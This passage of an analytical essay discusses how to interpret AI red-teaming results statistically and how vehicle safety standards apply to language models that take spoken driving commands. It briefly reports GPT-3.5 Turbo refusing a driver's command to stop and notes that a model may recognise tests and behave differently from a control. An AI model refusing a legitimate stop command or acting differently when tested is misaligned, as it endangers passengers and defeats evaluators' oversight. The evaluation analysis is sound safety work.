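Later critics have taken a similar view of red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it a small part of the necessary tools and criticizes testers for concentrating on technical flaws in models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI's framework 10% for proof that its safeguards are sufficient. The company wrote that it continually evaluates resistance to attacks and may involve outside red teams, but did not explain how or when.

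Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security firm APIsec, accepts the criticisms but rejects the conclusion that such tests are close to worthless. In her view, developers can calculate which claims a clean result supports. If a model produces no harmful answer to 520 independent prompts, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about one in 174, but cannot claim that the model is safe.

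The value of results from a red team that adapts its attacks depends on how well the team can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose two teams each break 90% of dangerous models, so both could report a 90% success rate, but the first breaks 10% of acceptable models and the second breaks 85%. If the first team fails to break a new model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. If the second team fails, the result is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model, and even five independent failures give a factor of just 7.6.

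To measure this, developers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. If they cannot break the control, their failure to break the new model means little. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but rarely report their success rate at breaking them. The control is less informative if the new model recognises tests and the control does not.

Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial rather than 100. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows how the count can become unclear. Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to harmful answers, a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt. But users receive answers, and the report omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per answer.

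Kaur uses standard statistical formulas but assumes the harm rates, because published estimates are sparse. The numbers are therefore less reliable than the advice on reporting, which would be useful even if every assumed rate were wrong.

A successful attack is easier to use as evidence than a failed one. It proves that the model can fail in that way, so it can refute the claim that a system cannot cause a certain harm, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument. A failed attack supports such an argument only to the extent that the testers were likely to succeed if the system had the ability. The developer should have to answer the defeater that the testers gave up too early.

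### Language models inside vehicles

When a language model helps to drive a car, engineers can apply ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 directly. Feakins and colleagues distinguish four uses: support functions such as voice recognition, help with hazard analysis before release, explanations of the car's decisions, and control. Wayve's LINGO-2 is one of their examples of explanation. A wrong explanation could persuade a supervising driver not to intervene, even though it doesn't steer the car.

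Their own subject is control. They build a safety argument for a car that takes spoken commands and concentrate on one hazard, steering that comes too late. The argument has two branches, one for delay and one for value alignment, and their trial of Talk2Drive with 30 commands provides the evidence. The time from speech to command was:

| Model | Average | Longest | Distance covered in the longest delay at 50 km/h |
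|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 17.5 seconds on average for the model's step alone. The team also stopped testing Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was too slow. They conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Two preview models are weak evidence for such a general claim, but even the fastest model in the table was too slow for an urgent command.

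A driver can wait three seconds after saying "You drive too aggressively", but perhaps not after saying "Stop here please". Engineers could let the language model handle preferences and destinations, and use a simple keyword detector or a button for "stop". That would also have avoided GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop.

Feakins and colleagues treat delay as a matter for ISO 21448 and find that the available remedies, such as faster computers and a different choice of model, do not fully solve it. This looks more like a gap in the technology than in the standard, because engineers can already analyse a late output as a performance insufficiency. Feakins and colleagues identify a clearer gap in how standards handle continuity. Language models are not designed to keep a consistent picture of the road from one moment to the next, and existing standards contain no guidance on dealing with this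 when a model plans the car's actions.

Their criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is that its suggestions for value alignment are hard to follow for a company that buys its model:

- The company can test the model against attacks and disturbances, but it cannot easily retrain it if the results are bad.
- It can specify values, but in practice this often means telling the model in plain words how to behave. Critics have compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse.
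- Reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its answers, takes a lot of resources and usually happens at the model's developer.
- It can add guardrails, but how a monitor for unsafe commands would work in the car remains unclear.

Engineers can address some of the failures in the trial without a theory of values. For example, they can write the requirement "the car begins to stop within one second of the command" and test it. The lack of guidance is more obvious for vague remarks. When the driver said "The front vehicle is weird", three models changed to the right lane and GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. The driver had not asked for anything, and either response could be dangerous, depending on the traffic.

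The trial also shows that such a system is hard to score. The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of commands, but that rule maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so agreement with it doesn't measure accuracy. In another run, the software transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", and the model still selected the stop action, which a test that checks only the final action would count as a success.

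A car maker can follow most of the practices above more easily than the developer of a general chatbot, because it can sample real commands, limit the model to a few manoeuvres and measure harm in physical terms. It would need to test far more than 30 commands, since even a perfect run of 30 is consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. Talk2Drive takes spoken instructions, so the trial provides no evidence about models that use camera images to drive.

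### What vehicle engineers could take from red-teaming

The positive control is probably the most useful idea. It tests the search itself, which a list of triggering conditions cannot do. Suppose a car maker trains ten detectors with a deliberate weakness, for instance by removing every image of a loaded trailer from the training data, and gives them to its search team without saying what is wrong. A search that finds nothing in the real detector is meaningful evidence if the team found the weakness in nine of the ten, but very weak evidence if it found only two. The team should also search detectors that meet their limits, to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

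Vehicle engineers could also test more of the system at once. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's work, describes attacks on complete products rather than on models alone. For a robotaxi, that would include the remote assistants. On a busy afternoon, a tester could send them ambiguous pictures of school buses and count the wrong answers. This might have exposed the weakness behind Waymo's January incident before a child was near the car.

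Engineers may also be able to adapt the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. A test fleet records many safe approaches to pedestrians, with varying amounts of room to spare. Engineers could extrapolate from the closest ones to estimate how often a larger fleet would have no room left. They would have to check that near misses and collisions have the same causes. A car that always brakes a little late may have many near misses and never hit anyone, while collisions may come from a car that usually brakes early but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian.
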